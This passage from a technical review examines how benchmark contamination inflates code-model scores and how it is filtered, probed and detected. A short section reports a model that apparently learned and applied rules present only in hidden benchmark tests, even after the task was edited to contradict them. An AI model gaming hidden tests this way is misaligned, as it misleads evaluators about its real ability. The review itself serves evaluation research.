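| Above 90, below 100 | 57 | 42% | 34 | 44% |
| Above 80, up to 90 | 93 | 40% | 39 | 8% |
| 80 or lower | 246 | 30% | 60 | 20% |

Most of the advantage is on problems with perfect matches. On HumanEval, the model did worse on problems with a match scoring between 80 and 90 than on those with no close match. These groups are small, so some of the variation is due to chance.

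To check whether the seen problems were easier, Riddell and colleagues looked at CodeGen-NL, a model trained on The Pile. Only 2 of the 104 MBPP problems seen in StarCoderData also had a perfect match in The Pile. CodeGen-NL solved 11.5% of the 104 and 21.7% of the rest, so the seen problems were harder for a model that had mostly not seen them. If they were also 10 points harder for StarCoderBase, $p$ would be about 24% and the inflation 9.9 points, so the 7.8-point fall on MBPP would be an underestimate.

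HumanEval's leaked problems seem to be easier than its clean ones, which would explain part of the 7.9-point fall. CodeGen-NL, which was trained on The Pile, solved 48.4% of the 31 problems seen in StarCoderData and 6.8% of the rest. The Pile also contained 16 of the 31, but the published percentages imply that CodeGen-NL solved between 3 and 7 of the other 15 (20% to 47%), compared with 4% to 7% of the problems that matched neither training set. The Pile may contain near-copies of those 15 that scored below 100 for similarity, which would weaken this inference. Riddell and colleagues conclude that the link between exposure and performance is independent of difficulty, which their data support for MBPP but not for HumanEval.

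The list of leaked problems also has errors. Dolos gave a perfect score to two functions, though one counts numbers that are at least zero and the other counts numbers that are at most zero. The search looked only for the reference solution, so it would also miss a differently written answer to the same problem.

Removing problems that a model saw in training can change the measured gap between two models. StarCoderBase led Pythia, another model trained on The Pile, by 23.8 points on MBPP. The lead shrank to 16.8 points after removing problems with a perfect match, and to 13.9 after removing all problems with a match scoring above 80. The order of the three models stayed the same.

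### Retraining without the matches

Removing the leaked files and retraining the model gives a more direct estimate of $p$, because the retrained model answers the same problems without having seen them. Riddell and colleagues call this the ideal test but lacked the resources to run it. Retraining on a small fine-tuning set takes much less compute.

*Textbooks Are All You Need* (2023) reports that phi-1, a 1.3-billion-parameter Python model, scored 50.6% on HumanEval after fine-tuning on CodeExercises, a set of about 880,000 short exercises written by GPT-3.5. To measure the effect of similar exercises on this score, the phi-1 team compared embeddings and syntax trees to find exercises that resembled HumanEval problems, removed those above a threshold syntax-tree match rate, and retrained the model. The thresholds ranged from 0.95, which removed 42,500 exercises, to 0.8, which removed 354,000.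 The table gives the results at those two thresholds and includes StarCoder, which had not trained on CodeExercises, for comparison.

| HumanEval problems | Number | Original phi-1 | Retrained phi-1 | StarCoder |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Similar exercise at 0.95 | 71 | 81.7% | 74.6% | 57.7% |
| No similar exercise at 0.95 | 93 | 26.9% | 32.3% | 29.0% |
| Similar exercise at 0.8 | 116 | 59.5% | 52.6% | 45.7% |
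| No similar exercise at 0.8 | 48 | 29.2% | 27.1% | 31.2% |

At a threshold of 0.95, the retrained model scored 50.6% overall, the same as before. It lost 7 points on problems with a similar exercise in the training data and gained 5 on the others. Removing leaks can't explain that gain, so scores probably vary between training runs by about as much as the effect being measured.

These results also show that a clean subset can exaggerate the effect of contamination. Retraining showed no overall inflation at this threshold, but the original model solved only 26.9% of the 93 problems without a similar exercise, almost 24 points below its overall score. Those problems are harder, since StarCoder also did twice as well on the problems with a similar exercise.

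At a threshold of 0.8, the overall score fell to 45.1%, still above StarCoder's 41.5%. The team took this as evidence that phi-1's performance didn't depend on contamination. However, the remaining exercises still resembled HumanEval, because they were also short Python functions to complete from a description, and GPT-3.5, which generated them, may have trained on the benchmark. The pruning also left phi-1's pre-training data unchanged. The experiment shows that phi-1 could outscore StarCoder without the most similar exercises, but it doesn't show how phi-1 would have scored after training on data less like the test.

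The 5.5-point fall is also ambiguous because the team deleted 40% of the exercises, and losing that much data may make a model worse even if none of it is contaminated.

In *The Lexical Imprint of Pre-training Data*, Kim, Chung and colleagues (2026) studied a filter that selects web documents whose word frequencies resemble those of seven multiple-choice benchmarks. To find out whether the filter worked by selecting leaked questions, they removed every document that shared a 13-gram with a benchmark, which was 0.13% of the 630 million documents. They then applied the filter again and trained new 1.34-billion-parameter models from scratch on 70 billion tokens, the same amount of training as before. The table gives average accuracy on the seven benchmarks.

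| How they selected the documents | Original | After removing matches |
|---|---|---|
| Word-frequency filter | 62.39% | 62.17% |
| Random sample | 58.26% | 58.77% |
| DSIR, an earlier selection method | 59.42% | 59.88% |

All three changes are within the normal variation between training runs (standard deviations of 0.26 to 0.56 points). The filter's lead over the random sample fell from 4.13 to 3.40 points, so leaked text explains little, if any, of that lead.

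This result doesn't show that 13-gram matches are generally harmless. Only 161 of the 36,934 test questions shared a 13-gram with the documents, so $c$ was tiny. By the inflation formula, contamination could have added at most a few tenths of a point, too little for a single retraining to detect. Kim and colleagues also describe the matches as overlap with passages rather than leaked answers. Contamination could raise scores much more on a code benchmark with a fifth of its solutions in the training data.

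### Retraining with a random control

Developers can separate the effect of the leaks from the effect of losing data by training one more model, from which they remove the same number of files at random. If losing that much data costs $\ell$ points, the two falls in score are approximately

$$\text{matches removed: } c\,(q-p)+\ell \qquad\qquad \text{random files removed: } \ell$$

and the difference between them is the inflation.

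*To See is Not to Master* (Zhang, Li and colleagues, 2026) used this control to test PriCoder, a method for teaching a model to use a company's private code library. The model writes practice examples from the library's documentation and trains on them. Because these examples might resemble the benchmark, the team removed any whose solution used exactly the same set of library functions as a benchmark solution. They also removed the 5% closest to the benchmark by embedding similarity, first comparing task descriptions and then solutions. The benchmark had 169 tasks for `ndonnx`, a recent library that the models barely knew.

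| Model and training data | Examples | pass@1 | pass@5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-Coder 7B, all examples | 20,000 | 47.99% | 62.76% |
| Qwen2.5-Coder 7B, similar examples removed | 18,346 | 46.63% | 57.82% |
| Qwen2.5-Coder 7B, random examples removed | 18,346 | 46.75% | 58.44% |
| LLaMA 3.1 8B, all examples | 20,000 | 32.31% | 50.57% |
| LLaMA 3.1 8B, similar examples removed | 18,432 | 32.25% | 49.52% |
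| LLaMA 3.1 8B, random examples removed | 18,432 | 32.43% | 49.58% |

Removing the similar examples cut Qwen's pass@5 by 4.9 points, but removing random examples cut it by 4.3, so the first drop alone is not evidence of contamination. The 0.6-point difference is within the variation between runs. When the team repeated the whole process with different random seeds, the standard deviations were between 0.33 and 1.49 points.

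The experiment used one training run per condition, so it could easily miss an effect of a point or two. It also involved no known leaks. Fewer than 1% of either model's examples used the same set of functions as a benchmark solution, and few were nearly identical to one by embedding similarity. Zhang and colleagues showed that the most test-like examples were no more useful than the others, but they did not measure how much an actual copy helps.

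A team that has a list of leaked problems can get a clearer answer by comparing the models on those problems alone. In the example at the start of this section, the leak adds 35 points on the 16 leaked VerilogEval problems, nearly three times the standard error of about 12 points at a 60% pass rate. Over the whole benchmark, it adds 3.5 points, which is less than the standard error of 3.9.

None of the Verilog projects that use the 0.5 filter reports a comparison of this kind. RTLCoder's data would work well for one. A team could train one model on all 27,000 samples, another without the 100 that scored above 0.5, and a third without 100 random samples, repeating each run with several seeds. The results would show whether the usual filter removes anything that affects the score.

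### Leaked problems without their solutions

How much a leak helps depends on whether the training data contains a problem's description, its solution, or both. In *Rethinking the effects of data contamination in Code Intelligence*, Yang, Lin and colleagues (2025) tested four cases: training data with only the inputs of the test items, only the outputs, both in separate places, or both as pairs. The tasks were generating code from a description, translating code between languages, and summarising code.

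They trained two small models, RoBERTa and GPT-2, from scratch on Java or Python functions. For each leak, they added test items to the pre-training data and removed the same number of random samples. They then fine-tuned and tested the models on each task.

They could not retrain the two large models, LLaMA 33B and StarCoder, so they built sets of 100 test items from code that was already in those models' training data. For comparison, they made a second version of each item with some names changed, such as `fieldName` to `fieldIdentifier`, so that the models would not have seen the exact text.

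The table gives the relative change in two text-similarity scores, BLEU and METEOR, when the models had seen the material.

| Leaked material | Models | Change in score | Statistically significant |
|---|---|---|---|
| Input only | Small and large | −3.1% to +3.6% | No |
| Output only | Small and large | −1.5% to +2.9% | No |
| Both, in separate places | Small and large | −1.8% to +1.8% | No |
| Both, as a pair | Small, after fine-tuning | −1.8% to +1.1% | No |
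| Both, as a pair | Large | +4.1% to +16.9% | Yes |

Only paired leaks helped the large models. When generating Java, for example, StarCoder had a BLEU score of 35.3 on the original items and 32.8 on the renamed ones. It is unlikely that the score fell because the new names made the code less natural and therefore harder to predict, since Yang and colleagues changed names in the same way for the input-only and output-only tests and found no significant difference there.

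The study is of limited use for code benchmarks because BLEU and METEOR don't measure whether a program passes its tests. Also, the five repeats for the large models used the same 100 items, so the significance tests provide little evidence about whether another 100 items would give the same result.

Riddell and colleagues searched only for solutions and found much higher pass rates on the problems whose solutions they located. This can be reconciled with the output-only result if the solutions in StarCoderData usually came with part of the problem. Riddell and colleagues point out that prompts often give the function's name and signature. Once a model has copied those, it can continue with a body it has memorised, so a file containing only the solution can still have the same effect as a problem paired with its solution.

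The same may be true of Verilog. VerilogEval gives the model a module header as well as a description, and a student's HDLBits solution starts with a similar header. The solution could therefore help the model even without a description, so the output-only result isn't a good reason to leave solutions in the training data. The result does suggest that a description without a solution is less harmful, and that developers who can check only one should check the code.

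### Repetition, model size and later training

Later training can hide the effect of a leak. GPT-2 gained nothing from paired leaks in the main experiment, in which Yang and colleagues fine-tuned it for 50 passes on up to 100,000 examples. When they tested it directly after pre-training, the leaks raised its BLEU score by an average of 54% and its METEOR score by 39%. Some of this gain remained after fine-tuning on a small dataset, but it tended to disappear after fine-tuning on a large one.

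For a Verilog model, the effect of a leak therefore depends on the stage of training at which it occurs. A benchmark solution in the base model's pre-training data may have little effect after fine-tuning on 165,000 other modules. Lighter fine-tuning methods, which leave most parameters unchanged, are less likely to remove the effect, as Hernández López and colleagues found. A solution in the fine-tuning data is a greater concern because little or no training follows that could overwrite it.

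Repetition generally makes memorisation more likely. GPT-2 went through its pre-training data 20 times, which helps explain why contamination raised its scores so much even though it had only 150 million parameters.

The effect of repetition is harder to measure in a real corpus. Riddell and colleagues ranked problems by the average score of their ten best matches, which is high only if the corpus contains many similar programs. StarCoderBase solved 72% of the top tenth of MBPP problems and 22% of the bottom tenth. But programmers write simple functions more often than complicated ones, so the problems whose solutions are repeated most may also be the easiest to solve without having seen those solutions.

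Repetition in the training data does not guarantee a correct answer either. One MBPP problem asks for the closest number smaller than n, and the reference solution returns n − 1. StarCoderData contained at least ten similar solutions, but StarCoderBase wrote a function that rounds down to a multiple of ten. A function that subtracts one can serve many purposes, so the model may not have learned to associate it with this description.

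Larger models seem to benefit more from exposure, though the evidence is thin. On MBPP, the gap between seen and unseen problems was 33 points for the 7-billion-parameter StarCoderBase and 37 points for the 15.5-billion-parameter version. On HumanEval, the gaps were about 41 and 42 points. For CodeGen-NL, the HumanEval gap grew from 42 points at 6 billion parameters to 52 at 16 billion, but only 20 problems were seen, so the larger model's higher score on them comes from just three more correct answers. These comparisons also can't show whether the larger models remember more or are better at programming.

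A larger model can have both a higher $q$ and a higher $p$ in the inflation formula, and inflation grows only if $q$ rises more than $p$. Leaked easy problems therefore add little to a strong model's score.

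## What a decontaminated training set does and does not guarantee

Developers who call a training set decontaminated have usually run one filter over it and deleted the matches. Let $D$ be the data that remains, $B$ the benchmark items on their list, $s$ the similarity score and $t$ the threshold. The filter then establishes that

$$s(d,q)\le t \quad\text{for every } d \text{ in } D \text{ and every } q \text{ in } B$$

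and nothing more. The model may also have learned from data outside $D$, its developers may test it on a benchmark outside $B$, and a close copy can score below $t$, as the VHDL version of the multiplexer does with a ROUGE-L of 0.38.

Kim and colleagues write that a model whose training pool has no benchmark overlap "cannot have memorized the items it is scored on". This is nearly right for word-for-word memorisation in their own experiment, because they scanned the whole source and trained from scratch. But they defined overlap as a shared 13-gram, and a reworded question may not share one with the original. Training on reworded HumanEval problems raised the CodeLlama models' scores by over 30 points. Most Verilog developers can't rule out even word-for-word memorisation, because they start from someone else's base model.

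### What base-model developers filter

The published filters for code models cover few benchmarks. *DeepSeek-Coder* (2024) removed code that shared a 10-gram with HumanEval, MBPP or two sets of maths problems. It used exact matches for test strings of three to nine tokens, which are too short to contain a 10-gram. The *Qwen2.5-Coder Technical Report* (2024) names the same four benchmarks. *Seed-Coder* (2025) names seven, all for software, and ends the list with "etc." None of the three mentions VerilogEval or RTLLM, so a student's HDLBits solutions could have stayed in the training data of all three models, and a team that fine-tunes one of them can't remove those solutions from the original data.

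A filter may also cover only part of a benchmark. *StarCoder 2 and The Stack v2* describes removing descriptions and solutions for HumanEval and MBPP, but only descriptions for APPS, so a repository of APPS solutions without the descriptions would pass.

A scan of one dataset also reveals little about contamination in another. Infini-gram mini's *Benchmark Contamination Monitoring System*, a public tracker, lists the share of each benchmark's items whose text mostly appears in a given corpus. For GSM8K, a set of school maths problems, the share was 0.7% in one web crawl from 2025, 74.2% in the next one listed and 7.3% in the one after that.

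The tracker lists at most 0.6% contamination for HumanEval in any of eight corpora, and 0.0% in The Pile. Yet Riddell and colleagues found perfect matches for 12.2% of HumanEval's solutions in The Pile's GitHub files. They searched for solutions, whereas the tracker probably compares prompts, since its contributors are asked to submit a benchmark's question field. The tracker's 0.0% therefore does not mean that The Pile is free of HumanEval solutions.

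### Base models that reproduce HumanEval

Outsiders can rarely search a base model's training data, but they can test the model for traces of it. In November 2026, Qin, Xie and colleagues tested four public base models for traces of 20 benchmarks (*Benchleaking Is Accelerating*, 2026). They used the normal test format, in which a few solved examples come before the problem to solve. They removed every rule that would stop the model after its answer, so it kept writing until it reached a length limit. A base model tends to continue the pattern with another problem and answer, and the team checked whether those extra problems came from the benchmark.

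A HumanEval problem counted as leaked only if the model wrote out the complete prompt and the complete reference solution together, with only differences in capitalization and spacing allowed. Paraphrases, renamed variables and different correct solutions didn't count, nor did text already in the input. By this rule, Baidu's ERNIE-5.5-Flash-Base reproduced 96.3% of HumanEval, Xiaomi's MiMo-V2.5-Base 73.8%, DeepSeek-V4-Flash-Base 9.1% and Tencent's Hy3-preview-Base 6.7%.

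In one run, ERNIE solved HumanEval problem 66 and then wrote out problems 67 to 70 in order, including the misspelling "examble" from the original. This is very hard to explain unless the training data contained the benchmark. The order suggests a copy of the whole file, such as a fork of the HumanEval repository, rather than solutions scattered over many projects. This doesn't show that anyone included the file on purpose. But a 10-gram search for HumanEval would have found a file like that, so the developers of ERNIE and MiMo either didn't run one or didn't run it on all of their data.

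The percentages depend heavily on what counts as reproducing a problem. HumanEval+ has the same problems as HumanEval but different reference solutions. ERNIE reproduced the prompts of 98.8% of HumanEval+ problems, but it reproduced both the prompt and the matching solution for only 6.1%. A low percentage is also weak evidence that the training data is clean, because the probe detects only what the model happens to write. Qin and colleagues make the same point about their results of zero.

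### The Anti-Hack score

The team calculates an Anti-Hack score by marking every leaked item wrong and leaving the number of items unchanged, to show how much of a model's score might depend on leaked items. The table gives this score for HumanEval and for the average over all 20 benchmarks. The fourth column, calculated from their figures, shows roughly how each model did on the HumanEval problems it didn't reproduce.

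| Base model | HumanEval | HumanEval, Anti-Hack | Solved among unreproduced problems | Average | Average, Anti-Hack |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ERNIE-5.5-Flash | 100.0 | 3.7 | 100% (of 6) | 85.2 | 68.6 |
| MiMo-V2.5 | 98.8 | 25.8 | 98% (of 43) | 80.0 | 75.0 |
| Hy3-preview | 88.7 | 82.6 | 89% (of 153) | 79.9 | 78.6 |
| DeepSeek-V4-Flash | 76.4 | 67.8 | 75% (of 149) | 78.0 | 76.5 |

ERNIE falls from first place to last on the average, and Hy3 moves from third to first. But Anti-Hack treats every leaked problem as one the model could not have solved, and many of them are easy. Suppose a share $c$ of the benchmark leaked, the model solves a share $r$ of the rest, and it would have solved a share $p$ of the leaked problems without the leak. Then

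$$\text{Anti-Hack}=(1-c)\,r,\qquad \text{score without the leak}=(1-c)\,r+c\,p$$

so the correction is too large by $c\,p$. On OpenBookQA, a set of science questions, ERNIE drops from 98.6 to 14.2. The other three models scored between 88 and 96 there without a single detected leak, so ERNIE's true level is surely nowhere near 14.

The change of ranking depends on the same assumption. Anti-Hack lowers ERNIE's average by 16.6 points. If ERNIE would have earned about 70% of those points without contamination, it would still rank ahead of the other three models, even with their original scores unchanged. That is plausible given how the others score on the same benchmarks. The clean subset doesn't resolve the question either, because ERNIE solved all six of the HumanEval problems it didn't reproduce in full but had reproduced the prompts of three of them.

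Anti-Hack can also deduct too little. Under the strict rule, ERNIE keeps 78.7 of its 84.8 points on HumanEval+, while a rule that needs only the prompt leaves it with 1.2. Some deductions are unrelated to leaks. WinoGrande consists of paired sentences that differ in one word, so a model that sees one sentence can write the other, and all four models "leak" 13% to 14% of the benchmark. Qin and colleagues warn that these matches are not evidence of leakage but deduct them anyway, which accounts for over a third of the points that DeepSeek and Hy3 lose.

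The probe is strong evidence that two of these models trained on HumanEval, but the Anti-Hack score is a poor estimate of how good they are. The score works better as a warning, because a gap of 96 points between the two scores means that HumanEval can no longer measure that model's ability.

### Later training stages

A benchmark can also leak through training done after the base model is built. Qin's team repeated Joachim Schaeffer and Tilman Räuker's audit of Kimi K3.1 Pro, a model from the Chinese company Moonshot AI. They gave it tasks from Terminal-Bench 4.0, which tests agents on command-line work with hidden tests, and used an automatic judge to look for rules that appear only in those tests. The model stated such rules on 9 of 63 tasks, compared with 1 for its predecessor. When the team asked it to list its instructions, it stated such rules on 34 of 66 tasks, compared with 6 for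 its predecessor.

Some of this could be good guessing. In one task, to write a four-part harmony in the style of Bach, the model listed the vocal ranges that the hidden test checks, but music textbooks give such ranges. Schaeffer and Räuker's own observation is harder to explain as guessing, because the model kept applying a hidden rule after they edited the task to contradict it.

A text filter would be unlikely to find this kind of leak, because filters compare problems and solutions, and the rules are in the test files. In reinforcement learning, the rule may not appear in any training text, since a model rewarded for passing a test can learn what the test accepts without reading it.

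### Filtering only the fine-tuning data

A Verilog team that has filtered its own training samples can say that they added no close copies of the benchmark, but not that the finished model never saw it, because the base model may have been trained on it. RTLCoder, CodeV and CodeV-R1 all describe filters for the data their developers added. None of the 20 benchmarks in the November study tests Verilog, so the extent of this problem for Verilog benchmarks is unknown.

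Reporting the gain over the base model rather than the raw score only partly corrects for contamination in the base model. If the base model has memorised an answer but fails to give it in the right format, fine-tuning on clean data can raise the score by teaching the format, and the gain then looks like new skill. Comparing models that share a base is safer than comparing models built on different bases, because models with the same base start with the same contamination.

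The continuation probe takes few resources, and a team can run it on its own base model before training begins. The team would show the model three VerilogEval problems with solutions, let it continue from a fourth, and search the output for the other 152 problems.

### Qwen2.5 and MATH-500

The developers of the base model may have filtered for the right benchmark and still left some of it in the data. In *Qwen2.5-Math Technical Report*, Yang, Zhang and colleagues (2024) describe removing pre-training text that shared a 13-gram with benchmarks such as GSM8K and MATH, if the longest common subsequence ratio also exceeded 0.6. The second condition can only keep more text in the data, although they present it as a way to reduce false negatives. They were stricter with MATH's own training set, removing problems that differed from a test problem only in a number.

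In *Reasoning or Memorization?*, Wu, Zhang and colleagues (2025) tested the resulting model on MATH-500, a sample of 500 problems from the MATH test set. They gave it the first 60% of each problem and asked it only to continue the text.

| Model and benchmark | Rest of problem reproduced exactly | Average ROUGE-L of the continuation | Correct answer given |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-Math-7B, MATH-500 | 54.6% | 0.78 | 53.6% |
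| Llama 3.1 8B, MATH-500 | 3.8% | 0.41 | 2.4% |
| Qwen2.5-Math-7B, LiveMathBench | 0.0% | 0.33 | 2.0% |
| Llama 3.1 8B, LiveMathBench | 0.0% | 0.32 | 1.0% |

The version of LiveMathBench used in the study came out in May 2025, after the Qwen2.5 models. Its problems may have less predictable endings than MATH's, which would explain why Llama also drops to zero. But less predictable endings can't explain why two models differ by 50 points on the same problems. More than half of MATH-500 was evidently in Qwen's training data, nearly word for word.

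How it got past the filter is unclear. The general model Qwen2.5-7B reproduced 21.2% of the problems in the same test, so part of the exposure probably predates the maths training. The later maths data either contained more copies or made the earlier ones easier to retrieve. Mathematical notation may also have broken up the 13-grams, and problems with fewer than 13 words can't match at all. The rule in the *Qwen2 Technical Report* (2024) divides the length of the common subsequence by the length of the shorter text, so under that version a long web page would not have lowered the score of a copy inside it.

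To check whether contamination had inflated their scores, the Qwen2 developers also rescored their models without any test item that shared a 13-gram with the training data. The scores stayed about the same, and they concluded that contamination had no significant effect. That check covered an earlier generation of models, and it relied on the same n-gram search to identify the clean items.

Wu and colleagues then reproduced an earlier finding by other researchers that reinforcement learning improved Qwen2.5-Math on MATH-500 even when the rewards were random. When they repeated the training on arithmetic problems that a program had just generated, only correct rewards produced a steady improvement. They conclude that random rewards help the model retrieve memorised answers. This is plausible but less certain than the completion result, because long arithmetic differs from contest maths in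 other ways, and because they found that much of the apparent gain came from the model adapting to the prompt format. The finding is a reason to be careful with any Verilog model that combines a Qwen base with reinforcement learning, although nobody has shown the same effect on VerilogEval.

### Why OpenAI dropped SWE-bench Verified

SWE-bench Verified is a set of 500 real bug reports from open-source Python projects. OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026) gives faulty tests as the first of two reasons for no longer reporting scores on it. Engineers reviewed 138 tasks that one of the company's models often failed and found serious flaws in 59.4% of them. These roughly 82 tasks made up 16% of the benchmark at a time when the best score was 80.9%. Many of the tests required details that the task never mentions, such as the name of a new function.

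The second reason is contamination. OpenAI had GPT-5 question three models, one each from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google, for up to 15 turns per task. For some tasks, all three reproduced the original fix or exact wording from the task description. Google's model did so when given little more than a task's ID number. GPT-5 had been given the answers, so a second model checked that it hadn't revealed them. The report includes examples but not the number of tasks that leaked.

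The two problems make each other worse. If a test requires something that the task doesn't mention, a model that has seen the fix has a large advantage. GPT-5.2 solved 31 tasks that OpenAI considered almost impossible. In one, the tests require an `edit_only` parameter, and the model's reasoning refers to the version of the Django library that introduced it. That information is in Django's public release notes. No reasonable filter would delete release notes for resembling a benchmark, and deleting them would make the model worse at Django.

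OpenAI recommended SWE-bench Pro as a replacement. The same questioning turned up fewer and milder cases there, and no complete fix.

### Tests on the model instead of the data

Three statistical tests try to detect contamination from a model's behaviour, without any search of its training data. Min-K% Prob takes the least likely tokens in a benchmark item, usually the bottom 20%, and averages the log-probabilities that the model assigns to them. Unfamiliar text normally contains a few surprising tokens, so a high average suggests that the model has seen the text. CDD, short for Contamination Detection via output Distribution, needs only the model's answers. It takes the model's most likely answer and 50 random samples, and computes the share of samples that are almost identical to it:

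$$\text{peakedness}=\frac{1}{50}\sum_{i=1}^{50}\mathbf{1}\big[\mathrm{ED}(s_i,s_0)\le\alpha\, l\big]$$

Here $s_0$ is the most likely answer, ED counts the token edits between two answers, $l$ is the length of the longest answer, and $\alpha$ is usually 0.05. The original method flags a problem if peakedness exceeds 0.01, so one matching sample out of 50 is enough to flag it.

*VeriContaminated* applied both tests to twelve models on VerilogEval and RTLLM. The table shows the share of problems flagged for five of them.

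| Model | VerilogEval, CDD | VerilogEval, Min-K% | RTLLM, CDD | RTLLM, Min-K% | VerilogEval solved |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 100% | 99.4% | 100% | 98% | 60.3% |
| GPT-3.5 | 98.7% | 97.4% | 100% | 100% | 36.5% |
| LLaMA 2 | 17.9% | 67.9% | 24% | 84% | 3.8% |
| DeepSeek-Coder | 26.9% | 9.6% | 58% | 8% | 19.9% |
| CodeQwen 1.5 | 25.6% | 4.5% | 78% | 10% | 17.9% |

The paper concludes that the two GPT models are almost completely contaminated and that this explains their better results. The evidence for this is weak. CDD flagged every VerilogEval problem for GPT-4o, yet GPT-4o failed about 40% of them, and GPT-3.5 failed almost two thirds. A model that had memorised the reference solutions would pass these problems. It is more likely that the models give consistent answers, right or wrong. When the answer is a single line such as `assign out = sel ? b : a;`, any competent model will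 write it the same way more than once in 51 tries.

The two tests contradict each other on the open models. LLaMA 2 looks heavily contaminated and CodeQwen mostly clean under Min-K%, but CDD gives the opposite results. At least one test must be wrong about each model. *VeriContaminated* acknowledges the disagreement and calls for methods designed for hardware code.

The paper's evidence from training data is firmer. Using Dolos, it found close structural matches for many benchmark solutions in the training sets of RTLCoder and VeriGen, another Verilog model, though independently written code for small circuits can also look the same. It also tests a correction, TED, which discards a model's most repetitive answers before scoring. Pass rates fell as TED discarded more answers, but they would probably fall for a clean model too, since the answers a model repeats are the ones it is most confident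 about.

CDD also misses real contamination. Sela (2026), in *No Memorization, No Detection*, fine-tuned small models of 70 to 410 million parameters on data with known leaks, then tested the detection methods on them. On the largest model, CDD exceeded 55% accuracy (guessing gives 50%) in only 7 of 27 conditions. Min-K% Prob did so in 25 and perplexity, a simpler measure of how predictable a text is, in 26. With full fine-tuning on data that included HumanEval problems once each, CDD was 52% accurate and Min-K% Prob 73%. With ten copies of each problem, their accuracy was 72% and 100%.

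This happens because a model can learn from a leaked item without repeating it word for word, and CDD detects only the repetition. Light fine-tuning methods, which many Verilog teams use, produce this kind of learning. Sela chose each test's cut-off on the same items used to measure its accuracy, so all of these figures overstate the tests' accuracy, and the HumanEval results come from only 64 problems. The models are also tiny by current standards, and larger ones memorise more easily, but a low CDD score still does not prove that the data is clean.

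*Detecting Data Contamination in LLMs via In-Context Learning* (Zawalski, Boubdir and colleagues, 2025) proposes CoDeC, a test for whole datasets. It measures how predictable each item is to the model, first alone and then after another item from the same dataset. The extra example usually helps if the data is unfamiliar, but if the model has trained on the data, the example adds nothing new and may interfere with what the model memorised. The CoDeC score is the share of items that the example makes less predictable.

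In tests on models with public training data, the score ranked datasets from the training data above unseen ones 99.9% of the time, compared with 78.5% for Min-K%. Fine-tuning a model on a dataset raised that dataset's score above 90%. About 100 items give a stable result, so VerilogEval is large enough. The team treats scores above 80% as a warning sign and recommends comparing several models, because some unseen datasets score as high as 60%.

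Zawalski and colleagues state that a high CoDeC score doesn't prove that the dataset was in the training data, since training on similar data has the same effect. For example, a Verilog model trained on VerilogEval's own fine-tuning pairs, which share the benchmark's style, could get a high score without having seen any of the test problems. CoDeC also needs token probabilities, which many commercial services don't provide.

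### Fresh and altered problems

New problems avoid the need to detect old leaks, but they are scarce in hardware design, which has no steady supply of programming contests. *LiveVerilogEval* (Young, Yu and colleagues, 2026) therefore makes new problems from old ones. A language model proposes bugs for an existing circuit and writes them into the code, and the changed circuit becomes the new reference design. The model then describes this design, and a formal tool checks whether solutions written from the description behave like the reference. From 206 VerilogEval and RTLLM problems, the process produced 73 questions based on 23 circuits.

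The team compared the answers of nine commercial models with the reference designs. The average Jaccard similarity was 50% to 58% on VerilogEval and 37% to 41% on RTLLM, but 28% to 30% on the new questions in LiveVerilogEval. The team infers that the two older benchmarks have probably leaked into the models' training data.

That inference is weak. The new references are deliberately odd circuits, and a conversion tool has rewritten all of them in its own style, so even a perfect answer would look less like them. Similarity also differs by more than 10 points between VerilogEval and RTLLM, although both are public. If the similarity came from memorised solutions, it should vary with how much each model memorised. But GPT-3.5 Turbo and GPT-5 have almost the same similarity on VerilogEval, 52% and 53%, although GPT-3.5 Turbo solves 34% of the problems and GPT-5 solves 83%. A fairer test would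 put the original circuits through the same conversion tool and compare again.

Pass rates are better evidence, but they don't all fall. The next table compares 15 VerilogEval problems with the questions made from them.

| Model | Original problems, pass@1 | Altered problems, pass@1 |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 93.3% | 72.6% |
| Claude 4 Sonnet | 86.6% | 70.9% |
| GPT-4o | 86.6% | 70.9% |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 80.0% | 72.6% |
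| DeepSeek-V3.1 | 73.3% | 70.9% |
| GPT-4 | 60.0% | 54.4% |
| Claude 3.5 Haiku | 53.3% | 67.1% |
| GPT-4o mini | 46.6% | 58.2% |
| GPT-3.5 Turbo | 6.6% | 40.0% |

Six models did worse and three did better, while on the questions made from RTLLM, six did better and three did worse. Young and colleagues report a significant decline across models, but these matched comparisons don't show one. With 15 original problems, each one is worth 6.7 points, so much of the change may be chance. The selection also makes the new questions easier, which could hide a real decline, because a question stays in the set only if a language model has solved it with the original circuit and the bug as hints. The models with the highest original scores fell the most, which either contamination or luck on a small set could explain.

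A drop on new problems needs a comparison with a model that hasn't seen the old ones. If $\Delta$ is a model's score on the old problems minus its score on the new ones, then roughly

$$\text{inflation}\approx\Delta_{\text{suspect}}-\Delta_{\text{clean}}$$

Suppose the suspect model falls from 80% to 60% and a clean model from 50% to 45%. The new problems are about 5 points harder, which leaves 15 points of the suspect model's drop unexplained. Another result in *Benchleaking Is Accelerating* lacks this comparison with a clean model. Qin's team reran MaxxBench, for which Gavin Lo and Justin Lo had changed the requirements or starting code of 89 familiar coding tasks. Two recent models scored 13 and 16 points lower than on the original tasks, but that may be because the changes made the tasks harder.

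Newly written problems are safe from contamination only until someone publishes them. OpenAI advises benchmark makers to password-protect the files they post and to include a canary string, a unique line of text that developers can search for to exclude those files from training data. Neither measure helps once someone has uploaded a solution without that string. Problems kept private stay uncontaminated longer, but outsiders can't check them for faulty tests.

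### What a decontamination report should disclose

The four symbols at the start of this section are also a good outline for a report. For $D$, developers list every dataset and training stage, including the base model's, and say which ones they scanned. For $B$, they give each benchmark's version and say whether they compared prompts, solutions, tests or all three. For $s$ and $t$, they give the tokeniser, normalisation, formula and threshold, along with the precision they measured on labelled pairs. *MixtureVitae* uses three standard steps, which are building the index, scanning the data and producing a leakage report, so the results are reported automatically.

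Qin's team also asks for contamination-adjusted scores. Because Anti-Hack overcorrects, it is better to publish the ordinary score, the score on the items with no match, and the Anti-Hack score, with the number of items used for each. The report should also include a continuation probe of the base model, which is often the only evidence people have about data they can't search.

A decontamination statement for a Verilog model could be as short as this example, which uses invented numbers: "No module in our 165,000 fine-tuning samples has a ROUGE-L above 0.5 with a reference solution from VerilogEval 1.0 or RTLLM 1.1, counting each symbol as a token. We did not compare descriptions. We could not scan the base model's training data, and its developers don't list either benchmark among those they filtered for. In a continuation test, the base model reproduced 4 of 156 VerilogEval problems."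 Readers could judge the model's score from these details, which the word "decontaminated" leaves out.
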